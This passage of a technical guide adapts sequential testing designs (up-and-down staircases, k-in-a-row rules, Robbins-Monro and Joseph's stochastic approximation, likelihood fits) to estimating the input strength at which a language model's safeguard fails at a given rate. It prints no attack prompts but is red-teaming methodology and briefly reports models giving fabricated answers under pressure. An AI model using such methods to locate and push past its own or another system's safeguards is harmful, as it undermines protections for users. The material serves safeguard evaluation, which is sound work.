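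In the second formula, (nB − A²)/n² is the variance of the failures' level numbers, and the constants convert it into an estimate of σ for a normal curve. Twelve trials are far too few to estimate σ well. If the ninth trial, at strength 6, had been a failure and the run had then ended 5R 6F 5R, there would still be five failures, one at 5 and four at 6. The median estimate would move only from 5.5 to 5.3, but the estimate of σ would drop from 0.70 to 0.31, and the formula is unreliable when the variance is that small.

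### The start, the step and the early trials

The usual advice is to use a step size between 0.5σ and 2σ. The Bureau gives this range, as does *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (Broniatowski and Miranda, 2021), a paper on metal fatigue in aircraft engines. σ is one of the unknowns, but the range is wide enough that a rough guess will do. If σ is 20, any step from 10 to 40 is acceptable. A tester with no idea of σ can first run a few trials at widely spaced strengths to find one that almost never causes a failure and one that almost always does. On a probit curve, the strengths with failure rates of 2.5 and 97.5 percent are about 4σ apart, so a quarter of the distance between the two strengths is a reasonable initial step size.

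A poor starting point wastes trials but doesn't necessarily bias the estimate. Suppose the tester in the example had started at 1 instead of 4 and seen refusals at 1, 2 and 3 before continuing as above. The five failures would be the same, so the Dixon-Mood estimate would still be 5.5. But the plain average of all strengths tested would fall from 5.33 to 4.67.

Testers who average strengths therefore discard the early trials, such as those before the first change of verdict. In the example, this removes the first two trials, and the other ten average 5.5. The tester should choose the cut-off rule before the run, because a tester who chooses it afterwards can adjust it until the estimate looks right.

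Another common estimate averages only the strengths at the reversals, the trials at which the staircase changes direction. The example has six, at strengths 6, 5, 6, 4, 7 and 5, and their average is again 5.5, though the three methods will not usually agree so exactly. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals, and using an even number of runs (series of steps in one direction) so that peaks and valleys balance. He cites simulations in which this simple average was more precise than a maximum-likelihood fit for experiments of fewer than 30 trials. The simulations used a response curve roughly symmetric about its median, and Levitt expected the bias to grow as the curve becomes less symmetric.

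Averaging reversals also gives extra weight to strengths far from the median. On model A, the staircase nearly always reaches 100 from below and nearly always turns back down there, so almost every trial at 100 is a reversal. Only half of the trials at 60 are reversals, so 60 gets 42 percent of all trials but only 32 percent of the reversals. Averaging reversals is a good quick check during a run, but afterwards a tester with a computer can fit a curve to all the trials.

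### Raising the strength after several refusals

The up-and-down rule finds x_0.5, which is rarely the most important threshold for a safeguard. To find a lower threshold, the tester can use the k-in-a-row rule, which raises the strength one step only after k refusals in a row at the same strength and lowers it one step after a single failure.

The probability of k refusals in a row is (1 − M(x))^k. The staircase balances where it is equally likely to leave a strength upward or downward, so

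(1 − p)^k = 1/2

p = 1 − 2^(−1/k)

With k = 1 this is the ordinary up-and-down rule.

| k | Target failure rate p | Average trials per move at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 29.3% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 20.6% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 3.1 |
| 7 | 9.4% | 5.3 |
| 69 | 1.0% | 50 |

The last column equals 1/(2p). Half of the visits to the target strength end in a failure, and each trial there fails with probability p, so a visit lasts 1/(2p) trials on average.

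The rule can aim only at the rates in this sequence, but more complicated patterns can aim at some rates in between. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020), the documentation for a program that runs and analyses sensitivity tests, lists several. In one of them, adapted to failures (F) and refusals (R), the strength goes up after RR or RFR and down after F or RFF. A single F lowers the strength only if it comes first. This pattern aims at a failure rate of 40.3 percent.

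In *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, Oron (2007) proved that the long-run distribution of trials under the k-in-a-row rule has a single peak, a point disputed in earlier literature, so the trials do not collect around a second strength. He also found that the rule settled faster and gave more precise estimates than other up-and-down designs aimed at the same thresholds.

With this rule, averaging the strength over all trials makes the safeguard look slightly weaker than it is, because visits to low strengths last longer. On model A with k = 2 and a step of 20, a visit to 20 usually takes two trials and a visit to 80 usually takes one. The target is x_0.293, or 49.1. Counting each visit once gives a long-run average strength of 48.9, but counting each trial gives 46.4.

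A tester who can query a model in parallel might prefer to run trials in groups of k, raising the strength if the whole group refuses and lowering it otherwise. This rule has the same target as running the trials one at a time. Levitt notes that it needs more trials, since the tester completes each group even if the first trial has already determined whether to raise or lower the strength. It may still take less time if the k outputs arrive together.

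### Unequal steps and biased coins

A weighted staircase changes the strength after every trial but uses steps of different sizes. Let the strength rise by u after a refusal and fall by w after a failure. At the target, the average move should be zero:

u(1 − p) − wp = 0

w/u = (1 − p)/p

To aim at a failure rate of 10 percent, the tester makes the downward step nine times as large as the upward one. A suitable ratio exists for any p, but the equation gives only the strength at which the staircase stops drifting. With a ratio of nine, a single failure sends the strength far below the target, and the average of the strengths tested may not equal x_p.

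In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) derived the same condition and used it to find the smallest change in acceleration that truck-driving experts could notice. The difference in acceleration rose twice as much after a wrong answer as it fell after a right one, a rule that targets two-thirds correct answers. Each driver did 20 trials per simulator setting. The researchers used the staircase only to choose the trials, then fitted a response curve instead of averaging the reversals.

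The biased-coin rule keeps one step size and makes some of the upward moves random. After a failure, the strength goes down one step. After a refusal, the tester raises it one step with probability b and otherwise repeats the same strength. The two directions balance when

b(1 − p) = p

b = p/(1 − p)

For a target of 10 percent, b is 1/9, and for 20 percent it is 1/4. At 50 percent, b is 1 and the rule becomes the ordinary staircase.

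Like the weighted staircase, the biased coin can target any failure rate, but it adds randomness. At a target of 9.4 percent, if the staircase is so low that the safeguard never fails, the k-in-a-row rule climbs one step every seven trials. The biased coin takes 9.6 trials per step on average, and sometimes 20 or more. The slower climb is probably one reason the k-in-a-row rule did better in Oron's comparison. A tester who wants exactly 10 percent could still use k = 7 and then estimate x_0.1 from a fitted curve, since 9.4 percent is close enough to put the trials in the right region.

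### Two staircases for the spread

A staircase aimed at the median puts few trials where they would help estimate the curve's slope. According to Levitt, placing trials one σ either side of the median is a good compromise, giving about 70 percent of the best possible precision for both the median and the spread. On a probit curve, these points are the 15.9 and 84.1 percent thresholds. One staircase can target the lower threshold by raising the strength after four refusals in a row, and another can target the upper threshold by lowering the strength after four failures in a row. Half the distance between the two threshold estimates is an estimate of σ.

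Levitt compared this pair with one aimed at 29.3 and 70.7 percent in an experiment where five listeners judged whether a sound came from the left or the right. The average estimates of the spread were almost the same, at 13.5 and 13.9 microseconds. Adjusted for the number of trials, the error variance was about 30 percent lower for the wider pair. The sample was small, but the difference was in the direction predicted by theory.

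He also recommends mixing the trials of the two staircases at random, so that a person cannot anticipate the next level. A language model tested in new conversations cannot anticipate the level anyway, but mixing is still worthwhile if a provider might update the model during the test, because the update would then affect both staircases at about the same time.

### Langlie's method

Langlie's method, from 1962, requires two limits instead of a guess at σ. The tester chooses a lower limit at which the safeguard should always hold and an upper limit at which it should always fail, and runs the first trial halfway between them. To choose each later strength, the tester counts back from the latest trial until the trials counted include equal numbers of failures and refusals. The next strength is halfway between the strength of the latest trial and that of the trial where the counting stopped.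 If the numbers are never equal, the next strength is halfway between the latest strength and the lower limit if the latest trial was a failure, or the upper limit if it was a refusal.

Roediger reproduces a 25-trial run from a 1973 paper by Einbinder. The run combines Langlie's method with the three-in-a-row rule to target the strength at which 20.6 percent of trials fail. The strength limits are 0 and 5. Three refusals in a row count as one "up", and any failure counts as one "down". The original test was physical, so a failure (F) means that the specimen responded.

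| Strength | Outcomes | Direction | Next strength is halfway to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | F | Down | 0 (lower limit) |
| 1.25 | F | Down | 0 (lower limit) |
| 0.625 | F | Down | 0 (lower limit) |
| 0.313 | RRR | Up | 0.625 |
| 0.469 | RRF | Down | 0.313 |
| 0.391 | RRR | Up | 0.469 |
| 0.430 | RRR | Up | 1.25 |
| 0.840 | RRF | Down | 0.430 |
| 0.635 | RRR | Up | 0.840 |
| 0.737 | F | Down | 0.635 |
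| 0.686 | RRR | Up | (end of run) |

The backward count causes the jump from 0.430 to 0.840. After two ups in a row, the tester has to go back six strengths, to 1.25, to find equal numbers of ups and downs, three of each. The method takes a large step when recent outcomes suggest that the strength is too low, and small steps when ups and downs alternate. A probit curve fitted to all 25 trials has a median of 0.86 and a spread of 0.29, which puts the 20.6 percent threshold at about 0.62, though this estimate is rough because the data include only six failures.

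Langlie's method works better for a steering coefficient, which can take any value, than for written pressure levels, which have no level halfway between the second and the third. It also relies on the limits being right. Each new strength is the average of two earlier strengths, or of an earlier strength and a limit, so it can never pass a limit. If the true threshold is above the upper limit, the strengths will approach that limit without reaching the threshold.

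### Where staircases fail

A step that is much too small makes the staircase slow. If a tester of model A starts at 20 with a step of 1, the staircase needs at least 40 trials to reach the median. A step that is much too large causes a problem that is harder to notice. With a step of 100 and a start at 0, the staircase alternates between 0, where the model almost never fails, and 100, where it almost always does. The Dixon-Mood estimate will usually be the midpoint, 50, even if the model's median is 45 or 55. The regular alternation makes the estimate look precise, but it mostly reflects the strengths that the tester chose.

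Broniatowski and Miranda's simulations use a step larger than the recommended half to two standard deviations, apparently by mistake. Their exponential curve has a standard deviation of 5, but they calculated the recommended range from the variance, which is 25, and chose a step of 15, or three standard deviations. From the starting strength of 5, one step down leads to −10, where failure is impossible, and one step up leads to 20, where it is 98 percent likely. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 100 trials each, the estimate of the curve's one parameter was on average 25 percent too low. This is weak evidence against staircases in general, because a step within the recommended range might have done better.

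The staircase can also reach the limit of the available strengths. One driver in the study by Lilljebjörn and colleagues answered correctly most of the time even at the smallest difference, 4 percent, so the staircase could go no lower. The same could happen at the top of a pressure scale. In the informal experiment on five pressure levels described earlier, the rate of fabricated answers rose only to 48.5 percent at the highest level. A staircase aimed at the median (50 percent) would have run many of its trials near that level, and averaging their strengths would have produced an estimate for a threshold that the test never reached. Many trials at the top or bottom strength are a sign of this problem.

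Levitt lists four common assumptions behind these tests and calls only one essential: the response curve must not reverse direction, at least in the region tested. If the curve drops back below 50 percent at high strengths, as in the earlier example, a staircase that starts too high will usually climb to the top of the range, and the tester may conclude that the safeguard is very strong.

A tester can check whether the failure curve is monotone by running two staircases, one starting at the bottom of the strength range and one at the top. If they settle at clearly different strengths, the curve is probably not monotone. If they agree, the curve is more likely to be monotone, but both runs may have missed a dip between the tested strengths.

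Small target rates require many trials even when the curve is well behaved. With k = 69, which targets a 1 percent failure rate, a run would take about 600 trials to make as many moves as the twelve-trial example, and only about six of those trials would be failures. Starting five steps too low would add 345 trials, all of them refusals. A failure recorded by mistake also adds many trials, because the staircase climbs back one step only after 69 refusals in a row.

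The alternative is to run a staircase near the median and calculate the low threshold from the fitted curve. Broniatowski and Miranda tried this with a normal curve (μ = 60, σ = 10), a step of 7 and 100 trials per run. The estimated mean was off by about 6 percent, but the estimate of σ averaged two and a half times the true value. The 0.1 percent threshold, whose true value is 29.1, was estimated to be below zero.

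That result is worse than a staircase should produce. By large-sample theory, the typical error in σ for such a run is about 22 percent, so something in the simulation or the fitting may have inflated the error. But even a 22 percent error would put the 0.1 percent threshold anywhere from about 22 to 36. The estimate of the median would hardly change, so a staircase that appears to estimate x_0.5 well can still estimate the threshold for rare failures poorly.

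## Stochastic approximation

In a staircase with a fixed step, the strength keeps moving around the threshold for as long as the test runs, so the tester has to estimate the threshold from an average or a fitted curve. In stochastic approximation, the steps shrink as the test goes on. The strength approaches x_p, and the tester can use the last value as the estimate. Robbins and Monro gave the first formal version in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951). They credited the idea of a converging series of tests to the 1946 Navy report in which Anderson, McCarthy and Tukey described their staircase.

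### The Robbins-Monro rule

The tester picks a starting strength x_1 and a list of positive numbers a_1, a_2, and so on. After trial n, with verdict y_n, the next strength is

x_(n+1) = x_n − a_n(y_n − p)

A failure (y_n = 1) lowers the strength by a_n(1 − p), and a refusal (y_n = 0) raises it by a_n p. If a_n never changed, this would be the weighted staircase of the previous section. Robbins and Monro instead let a_n shrink, subject to two conditions:

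a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … = ∞

a_1² + a_2² + a_3² + … < ∞

If the sum of the a_n were finite, the strength could change by only a limited total amount and might never reach the threshold. If the sum of their squares were infinite, as it is with a constant step, random verdicts could keep moving the strength away from the threshold forever. Choosing a_n = c/n, for any positive constant c, avoids both problems.

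The proof follows the average squared distance from the threshold, E_n:

E_(n+1) = E_n − 2a_n D_n + a_n² V_n

D_n is the average of (x_n − x_p)(M(x_n) − p). It is never negative, because the failure rate is above p when the strength is above x_p and below p when the strength is below it. V_n is the average of (y_n − p)², which is at most 1. The last term is the noise that the verdicts add, and its total is finite because the squares of the a_n have a finite sum. The middle term pulls the strength toward x_p, and because the a_n have an infinite sum, it keeps doing so until E_n reaches zero.

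The proof assumes that the failure rate never falls as strength rises and that the curve has a positive slope where it crosses p. It does not assume a probit curve or any other particular shape. Robbins and Monro did not claim that the method was efficient, and thought that better estimators doubtless existed for any given curve.

They left the choice of c open. Later work, beginning with Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, led to the standard choice

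a_n = 1/(n M′(x_p))

where M′(x_p) is the slope of the response curve at the threshold. In large samples this gives the smallest error the rule can achieve. For model A from the first section (median 60, spread 20), the slope at the median is about 0.02, so a_n is about 50/n. The first verdict moves the strength by 25, the second by 12.5 and the third by about 8. After 100 trials the typical error is about 2.5.

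The tester does not know the slope and has to guess it. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, gives the cost of a wrong guess. If the guess is g, the variance of x_n in large samples is about

p(1 − p) / (n g(2M′(x_p) − g))

provided that g is less than twice the true slope. A guess of half the true slope, or one and a half times it, raises the variance by a third. Above twice the true slope, the steps are so small that the error no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a long test it is therefore safer to guess too low than too high, although a low guess makes the early steps larger.

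A tester who queries a model in parallel can run r trials at each strength and replace y_n with the fraction that failed. Robbins and Monro showed that the strength still converges. With p = 0.1 and r = 10, one failure leaves the strength unchanged.

### Why the standard rule struggles with rare failures

At p = 0.01, a failure moves the strength by 0.99a_n and a refusal moves it by 0.01a_n, so a failure moves it 99 times as far. At the threshold these moves cancel on average, because refusals are 99 times as common as failures. But the refusals that should make up for an early failure come later, when the steps are smaller.

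Joseph works through an example from Wetherill, who studied the rule by simulation in 1963. The target is p = 0.25, the curve is logistic with a slope of 0.1875 at the target, and the test starts exactly at the threshold. The first trial has a one in four chance of being a failure, which would lower the strength by 0.75/0.1875, or 4 units. At that strength the failure rate is 0.6 percent. Successive refusals then raise the strength by 0.67, 0.44, 0.33 and so on, and it takes 30 of them to return to the threshold.

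Thirty is the minimum, because any further failure lowers the strength again. The probability of 30 refusals in a row along this path is about 2 percent.

Smaller targets are far worse. After a failure on the first trial, the number of trials n needed to return to the starting point, if all the rest are refusals, satisfies

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≥ 1/p

The slope cancels out, so a better guess at it does not help. The strength returns after about 12,400 refusals at p = 0.1, and after a 44-digit number of refusals at p = 0.01.

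A real test would not go this wrong, because the tester would not let the strength fall below zero. For model A at p = 0.1, the threshold is about 34, and a failure there on the first trial would lower the strength by 103. Even if the drop stopped at zero, the strength would need 30 refusals to return to 34.

Wetherill found that the rule worked well at the median and very poorly far from it. He recommended using it only for thresholds close to x_0.5.

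### Joseph's modified rule

Joseph replaced the fixed target p in the rule with a number b_n that changes from trial to trial:

x_(n+1) = x_n − a_n(y_n − b_n)

He chose a_n and b_n by treating the threshold as uncertain. The tester's best guess before the test is x_1, with standard deviation τ_1. The uncertainty remaining after each trial is τ_n. Z_n is the error x_n − x_p, and M(Z_n) is the failure rate at that distance from the threshold.

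Joseph required the error to average zero after every trial, which gives

b_n = E[M(Z_n)]

This is the failure rate the tester should expect on trial n, averaged over all the places where the threshold might be. Among the rules that meet this requirement, he chose the a_n that makes the expected squared error smallest:

a_n = E[Z_n M(Z_n)] / (b_n(1 − b_n))

The numerator is the covariance between the error and the verdict, and the denominator is the variance of the verdict. So a_n is the slope from regressing the error on the verdict, and each move is the best linear correction based on a single verdict.

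Both formulas depend on the unknown curve. Joseph approximated it with a probit curve that has the right height and slope at the threshold:

M(z) ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + βz)

If the true curve is probit, β is 1/σ. He also approximated the distribution of Z_n with a normal one. Writing ν_n for β²τ_n² and φ for the normal density, the rule becomes

q_n = Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1 + ν_n)

b_n = Φ(q_n)

a_n = ν_n φ(q_n) / (β √(1 + ν_n) b_n(1 − b_n))

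ν_(n+1) = ν_n − β² a_n² b_n(1 − b_n)

When ν_n is large, q_n is close to zero and b_n is close to one half. As the uncertainty shrinks, b_n moves toward p. Early in a test for a low failure rate, the strength may well be too high, so a failure is not very surprising and should lead to a smaller correction than the standard rule makes.

If p = 0.1, β = 1 and ν_1 = 1, so that the initial uncertainty is as large as the spread of the curve, then q_1 is −1.28/1.41, or −0.91, and b_1 is about 0.18. A failure on the first trial lowers the strength by 1.03σ, and a refusal raises it by 0.23σ. Under the standard rule, the corresponding moves are 5.13σ and 0.57σ. The table continues the calculation, with all moves in units of σ.

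| Trial | b_n | Failure, Joseph's rule | Refusal, Joseph's rule | Failure, standard rule | Refusal, standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −1.03 | +0.23 | −5.13 | +0.57 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.86 | +0.17 | −2.56 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.58 | +0.10 | −1.03 | +0.11 |
| 10 | 0.13 | −0.37 | +0.05 | −0.51 | +0.06 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.22 | +0.03 | −0.26 | +0.03 |

Almost all of the difference between the two rules comes early, and by trial 20 they are nearly the same. If the test starts at the threshold and the first trial is a failure, Joseph's rule returns to the threshold after 13 refusals, while the other rule takes about 12,400. For model A, with σ = 20, that first failure would lower the strength by about 21 under Joseph's rule, instead of 103.

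In Wetherill's example, Joseph set the initial uncertainty so that the first failure lowers the strength by 4 units under both rules. Under his rule, the strength then returns to the threshold after 5 refusals, compared with 30 under the other rule. The probability of 5 refusals in a row along this path is about 63 percent.

Joseph proved that his rule converges if the a_n meet the two original conditions and b_n approaches p quickly enough, in the sense that

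Σ a_n |b_n − p| (a_1 + … + a_(n−1)) < ∞

The formulas above satisfy all three conditions. The proof also holds when the true curve is not probit and when the guess at β is wrong, although a bad guess slows convergence.

The rule also gives an interval for the threshold, centred on x_(n+1) and based on the standard deviation τ_(n+1). In the example in the table, τ falls from 1 to 0.36 after 20 trials. For model A, the 95 percent interval then extends about 14 either side of the estimate. The tester can calculate this width before the first trial, because a_n, b_n and ν_n do not depend on the verdicts. This helps in planning a test, but it also means that surprising results cannot widen the interval, which may be much too narrow if β or τ_1 is wrong. Xiong and Xu, in *Confidence Intervals from Stochastic Approximation*, avoid assuming a shape for the curve by using Joseph's rule to search for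 the two ends of a confidence interval.

### How much the modification helps

Joseph compared the two rules on six simulated curves: normal, uniform, logistic, extreme-value, skewed logistic and Cauchy. The Cauchy curve has very heavy tails, and two of the others are asymmetric, so this was a fair test of the probit approximation. He ran 1,000 repetitions at each of several values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. Each run had 20 trials and a random starting point, usually within two units of the threshold. His rule had a smaller mean squared error throughout, and the difference was small near the median but large toward p = 0.1 and 0.9. The conclusions were essentially the same when he doubled the initial uncertainty.

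Joseph's rule had one advantage in this comparison, because it used the size of the initial uncertainty while the standard rule used only the starting point. A tester can also give the standard rule this information. Joseph, Tian and Wu show in *Adaptive Designs for Stochastic Root-Finding* that, for normally distributed measurements, a prior on the threshold adds a constant to n in the formula for a_n, which makes the early steps smaller. If a tester applies this to the example with p = 0.1, the constant is about 2.9, and a first failure lowers the strength by 1.31 instead of 5.13, which is close to the 1.03 under Joseph's rule. Much of the improvement on the first step therefore comes from knowing roughly where the threshold is. Changing p to b_n improves the upward steps more, since a first refusal raises the strength by 0.23 under Joseph's rule but only 0.15 under the adjusted standard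 rule.

Goetz (2025) studied another way to build prior information into the Robbins-Monro rule, and notes that an accurate prior speeds up the early stage but an inaccurate one slows convergence. If a tester using Joseph's rule is too confident in x_1, the early steps will be too small to correct a bad start. It is probably better to set τ_1 too large than too small, since too large a value mainly causes some extra movement at the beginning.

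The slope is harder to deal with. The tester could estimate it during the test by regressing the verdicts on the strengths, then use the estimate to update a_n. In theory this loses nothing in large samples, but Joseph and colleagues point out that stochastic approximation, much like a staircase aimed at the median, yields little information about the slope. Cheung adds that the resulting instability may cancel out the benefit in small and moderate samples. The tester could instead run some trials at widely spaced strengths first and estimate the slope from those. The three-phase design does something similar, fitting a curve before it switches to Joseph's rule for the final trials.

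Joseph looked only for the best design of the Robbins-Monro type. With yes-or-no data, designs that refit a curve to all of the trials after each verdict generally do better than the standard Robbins-Monro rule, because each of its steps uses only the latest verdict and the current strength. But stochastic approximation is simple enough that a tester can work out every step in a spreadsheet before sending the first prompt, and it converges under weak assumptions.

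### Targets near one percent

Joseph's simulations stopped at p = 0.1. *A Skewed Version of the Robbins-Monro-Joseph Procedure for Binary Response* (Wang, Tian and Wu, 2015) reports that his rule does not perform well at values of p such as 0.01 and 0.99.

The formulas suggest why. With p = 0.01, β = 1 and ν_1 = 1, b_1 is 0.05. A failure on the first trial lowers the strength by 1.46 and a refusal raises it by 0.077, so a failure still moves it 19 times as far. If the test starts at the threshold, recovering from a first failure takes more than 300 refusals. This is far fewer than under the standard rule, but still more trials than many whole tests include. A failure recorded by mistake does as much harm here as in a staircase, and at this target even a small rate of such mistakes could outnumber the safeguard's real failures.

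Wang and colleagues changed what the rule minimises. Joseph's squared error treats a strength that is 5 units too high as exactly as bad as one that is 5 units too low. Their version uses an asymmetric squared error, with different penalties for overshooting and undershooting:

loss = w₁Z² if Z > 0, and w₂Z² if Z < 0

When failures are rare, a tester who sets the strength too high soon sees failures that reveal the error, but one who sets it too low sees a long run of refusals, much like the run expected at the threshold itself. According to Wang and colleagues, the unequal penalties speed up convergence, and their simulations show clear advantages at extreme values of p.

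Changing the penalties, however, cannot add information to the verdicts. At the true 1 percent threshold, a run of 200 trials contains two failures on average, and about 13 percent of such runs contain none. The skewed rule can make better use of a few failures, but in a run without any, it can only raise the strength at a rate the tester chose in advance.

### Using graded scores

Judges often give a score, such as a harmfulness rating from 0 to 10, which the tester turns into a verdict by choosing a cutoff. This discards information. With a cutoff of 5, outputs scored 0 and 4.9 both count as refusals, although the second was much closer to a failure.

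Medical researchers have the same problem when they call a drug dose toxic if a blood measurement exceeds some limit. Cheung and Elkind (2010), in *Stochastic approximation with virtual observations for dose-finding on discrete levels*, developed a version of the Robbins-Monro rule that uses the measurement itself. Suppose that at strength x the scores are normal with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), and that a score above t counts as a failure. The failure rate is p where

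m(x) + z_p s(x) = t

Here z_p is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, which is 1.28 for p = 0.1 and 2.33 for p = 0.01. The tester runs a small group of trials at each strength and estimates the left side from the group's average and standard deviation, with a correction for the group size. If the estimate for group i is O_i, the next strength is

x_(i+1) = x_i − (O_i − t)/(i b)

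where b is a guess at the slope of m(x) + z_p s(x). A tester can see from a group of scores that the safeguard is close to failing even if no score passes the cutoff. The steps also no longer have the extreme imbalance between failures and refusals.

Cheung calculates how many more trials a yes-or-no method would need for the same precision, assuming normal scores and the best choice of slope for both methods. The yes-or-no method he uses refits a logistic curve, which makes it a stronger baseline than the standard Robbins-Monro rule. For groups of three, it needs at least 1.238 times as many trials, with the minimum at p = 0.12. His formula gives the following values.

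| Target failure rate | Groups of 3 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 1% | 2.56 | 3.41 |

At a target of 1 percent, 100 graded trials in groups of ten would be worth about 341 yes-or-no trials. At 10 percent the gain is much smaller, especially for groups of three, where it may not justify the extra work of getting reliable scores from the judge.

These gains depend on the scores being roughly normal, and language model scores may often not be. A model may refuse outright or comply fully, with little in between. In an invented example, 97 percent of outputs score 0 and 3 percent score 10, so with a cutoff of 5 the failure rate is 3 percent. The scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and a normal distribution with those values would exceed 5 only 0.3 percent of the time. A test that assumed normal scores and targeted a 3 percent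 failure rate would raise the input strength even though the safeguard was already failing at that rate, and would overestimate the threshold.

The error is worst when p is small, because the method then relies on the normal curve to predict scores the tester has rarely seen. This is also where the expected gain is greatest. Before using graded scores, a tester should plot them at two or three strengths. If the scores form two clumps, verdicts are safer.

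Graded scores can also be used to estimate a different target, the strength at which the average score reaches some level. This avoids relying on the normal tail, but an average score is not a failure rate. The standard rule can still converge slowly from a poor starting point. In one simulation by Joseph and colleagues, the measurements had little noise, but the curve was much steeper at the start than at the target. The rule's first step went well past the target, and later steps were too small to bring it back. After ten trials its typical error was about 0.27, compared with about 0.03 for their own method, which gives more weight to measurements near the target.

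### Fixed levels

Like Langlie's method, the Robbins-Monro rule is hard to use with written pressure levels or whole numbers of turns, because it can produce a strength that falls between two available values. The obvious solution is to round each new strength to the nearest available value.

Cheung shows that rounding can leave the test stuck at one level. In his example the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the target is p = 0.2, the slope guess is 0.2, and trials come in pairs. The first pair, at level 1, has no failures, so the strength rises to 2. One trial in the second pair fails. The rule gives 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which rounds to 1. From then on, a pair without failures raises the strength to at most 1.33, which rounds back to 1, so the test stays at level 1 however many pairs without failures follow.

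This is fairly common. If level 2 has a failure rate of exactly 20 percent, which makes it the right answer, the second pair contains at least one failure 36 percent of the time. More generally, once the steps are smaller than half a level, no verdict can change the level.

Cheung and Elkind solved the problem for graded scores by keeping an unrounded strength x* alongside the level x that the tester actually uses. They adjust each group's result for the gap between the two:

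V_i = O_i + b(x*_i − x_i)

x*_(i+1) = x*_i − (V_i − t)/(i b)

The next group then runs at the level nearest to x*_(i+1). V_i is called a virtual observation because it stands for the result the tester might have seen at x* if the curve rose with slope b between levels. Small moves add up in x* instead of being lost to rounding. The tester also knows the slope near each level, because they chose it, and can use the best step size without estimating anything.

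This version settles on the right level if the neighbouring levels have sufficiently different failure rates. In simulations based on real trial data, Cheung and Elkind found it more accurate than the continual reassessment method, a common clinical design. That method refits a curve after each group and then tests the level whose estimated rate is closest to the target. Cheung and Elkind's version needs continuous measurements, and Cheung says that extending it to other kinds of data needs further research.

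When each trial gives only a pass or a fail and the input strength is limited to fixed levels, *A Stochastic Approximation by Observations on a Discrete Lattice Using Isotonic Regression* (Mukerjee, 1981) fits a non-decreasing curve to the observed failure rates and estimates the threshold as the point where the curve crosses p. The method makes no other assumption about the curve's shape. The tester still needs a rule for choosing levels, and always testing the level whose fitted rate is closest to p can get stuck at one level, as rounding can. For example, if level 2 has one failure in two trials and level 1 has none, more trials at level 1 cannot lower the fitted rate at level 2 below 50 percent.

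In a clinical trial, returning to level 2 to check would expose more patients to a dose that might be toxic, but a language model tester can run another 50 trials there. Cheung notes that designs which spread their trials over several levels, such as the biased-coin staircase, eventually find the right level, and that their drawback is the harm to patients. In safeguard testing, their only drawback is the price of the queries.

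Even a good rule often picks the wrong level in a short test with fixed levels. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials based on Bayesian stochastic approximation* reports that, with 30 subjects, its method chose the correct dose about 60 percent of the time when that dose was at a low or middle level.

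## Designs that fit the whole curve

A staircase or a Robbins-Monro rule sets the next input strength from the latest verdict, or the latest few. A tester can instead fit a response curve to all the trials so far and use it to choose the next strength. *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments* (Wu, 1983) proposes a simple version, in which the tester fits a logit curve after each trial and runs the next trial at the strength where the fitted failure rate equals p. In Wu's simulations of 12 to 35 trials, this design needed 25 to 60 percent fewer trials than its nearest competitors among staircase and stochastic approximation designs.

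### The likelihood of a run

The likelihood is the probability of the observed verdicts, given particular values of the median μ and the spread σ. If the trials are independent and the curve is probit, it is

L(μ, σ) = ∏ Φ(z_i)^(y_i) (1 − Φ(z_i))^(1 − y_i)

where z_i = (x_i − μ)/σ. Each failure contributes its fitted probability, Φ(z_i), and each refusal contributes 1 − Φ(z_i). The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of μ and σ that make the product largest. The formula is the same whether the tester fixed the strengths in advance or chose each one after seeing the earlier verdicts.

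The twelve-trial staircase run described earlier had no failures in two trials at strength 4, one in five at 5, three in four at 6 and one in one at 7. The maximum-likelihood fit to these results has a median of about 5.55 and a spread of about 0.63, close to the Dixon-Mood estimates of 5.5 and 0.70. But under a curve with a median of 5.5 and a spread of 2, the same results are still about a quarter as likely as under the best fit. These twelve trials therefore cannot rule out a spread three times as large as the estimate.

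For the logit curve, the best fit satisfies two equations:

Σ M(x_i) = Σ y_i

Σ x_i M(x_i) = Σ x_i y_i

The first makes the curve's predicted number of failures equal the observed number. The second does the same for the sum of the strengths at which failures occurred.

### When the verdicts do not overlap

These estimates do not always exist. Silvapulle proved in 1981 that a unique finite fit requires overlap, which Neyer, in *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs*, describes for tests with one varying strength. Some failure must have occurred at a lower strength than some refusal:

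min(x with y = 1) < max(x with y = 0)

In an invented test, a model refuses at strengths 20 and 40 and fails at 60 and 80. The table shows the likelihood for curves with a median of 50.

| Spread σ | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 (rounded) |

The likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks, and the fitted curve turns into a vertical step. The step could be anywhere between 40 and 60, because every position in that gap fits the verdicts perfectly. All thresholds coincide on a vertical step, so a tester who took the fit literally would report that x_0.01 equals x_0.5 and that the safeguard never fails just below that strength.

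More trials inside the gap cannot solve this. A failure at 50 would shrink the gap to 40–50, and a refusal at 50 would shrink it to 50–60. Wu, in *A new procedure for sensitivity testing with two stress factors*, calls this being trapped in separation. The tester has to find a refusal above 60 or a failure below 40.

Rounding can cause the same problem. In a 17-trial run that Roediger prints, the program recommended strengths such as 1.397 and 1.405, but the operator entered both as 1.4. The run ended with both refusals and failures at 1.4, only refusals below it and only failures above it, so the fitted median was 1.4 and the fitted spread was zero. A language model tester could get a similar result with 20 trials at each of three strengths if the model never failed at the lowest, failed seven times at the middle and always failed at the highest. Mixed verdicts at two different strengths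 satisfy the condition.

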